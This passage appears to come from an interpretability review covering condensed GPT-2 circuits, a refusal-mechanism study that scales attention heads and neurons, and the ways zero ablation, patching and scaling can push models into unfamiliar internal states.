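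The patch to the subject-inhibition heads does produce different scores, and patching random connections instead changed the answer as predicted in at most 4% of cases. The higher score doesn't make the condensed circuit a more accurate description of GPT-2. The published account describes the unmodified GPT-2, which has the lowest score of the three. Perhaps other routes through the full model still carry the original information after the patch, while a small circuit has fewer such routes. The condensed circuit follows the published account more cleanly partly because training and pruning have made it simpler than the full model.

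In a more demanding test of the condensed circuits, Senthil Kumar replaced each head that feeds the output with a different head from the same layer. Across four tasks and eight models, accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits. The choice of heads therefore matters in these circuits, but the failure of the substitutes is less surprising because the add-on weights had been trained to work with the original heads.

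In the refusal study, scaling up any one of the three groups raised the safety rate in every model under both attacks, which supports the claim that each group can promote safe responses. But the same increases would be expected whether the groups act in the proposed chain or the heads and neurons promote refusal separately. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would need the combined edit that doubles the detection heads while holding the refusal heads' outputs fixed.

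### How far each edit takes a model from its normal states

A model may fail after an edit because it has lost something it needs or because later layers receive an input unlike those they normally process. Senthil Kumar avoids zero ablation because replacing a connection's usual signal with zero can introduce such an unfamiliar value that the damage is weak evidence of the signal's importance. The condensation experiments instead use the signal's value from a similar prompt with a different answer.

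Amplification raises the same concern. Doubling a write moves the stream exactly as far as zero ablation does, but in the opposite direction, and larger factors move it further.

How unusual the new state is depends on how the component normally behaves. For example, a head's output along some direction might average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, while a neuron might have an activation of 3 on one token in thirty and 0 otherwise. The table shows what each edit does when the head is at 10 and the neuron is at 3.

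| Edit | Head | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0, which is 10 standard deviations below normal | 0, its usual value |
| Replacement by the average | 10, a typical value | 0.1, a value it never takes |
| Patching from another prompt | Usually between 8 and 12 | 0 or 3 |
| Scaling by 1.1 | 11, still a common value | 3.3, slightly above its peak |
| Scaling by 2 | 20, which is 10 standard deviations above normal | 6, twice its peak |

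For the head, zero ablation and doubling are equally extreme, so the unfamiliar value could be the cause of a result from either. For the neuron, zero ablation gives it an ordinary value, while doubling creates an activation that the later layers have never received. Patching is the safest of these edits for both because it uses values that each component takes in normal operation.

Even patching can create an unusual combination of activations. When Chu and colleagues patch the detection heads, those heads write what they would for "model" while the rest of the stream still represents "bomb". Each part is normal, but no single prompt would produce both. The problem grows with the number of patched components, so patching one head usually disturbs the model less than patching 31.

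Researchers can measure the disturbance directly by comparing the internal states of the pruned and original models. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did this with CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of states have the same structure. Among the four models with 30% of their heads or neurons removed, the ranking by similarity in the last layers matched the ranking by score on the John and Mary task. The model that copied the wrong name most strongly was the least similar to the original, at 0.51. By perplexity, it was only the third most damaged. The match between similarity and task scores may be partly luck, since it didn't hold when they removed 70%.

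CKA ignores changes in the overall size of the states, so researchers studying scaled models would also need a measure such as the average length of the residual stream vectors at each layer. They could then find a scale factor for random heads that disturbs the later layers as much as doubling the circuit does. If doubling the circuit still produces many more refusals than scaling the random heads, an unfamiliar internal state is unlikely to be the main cause.
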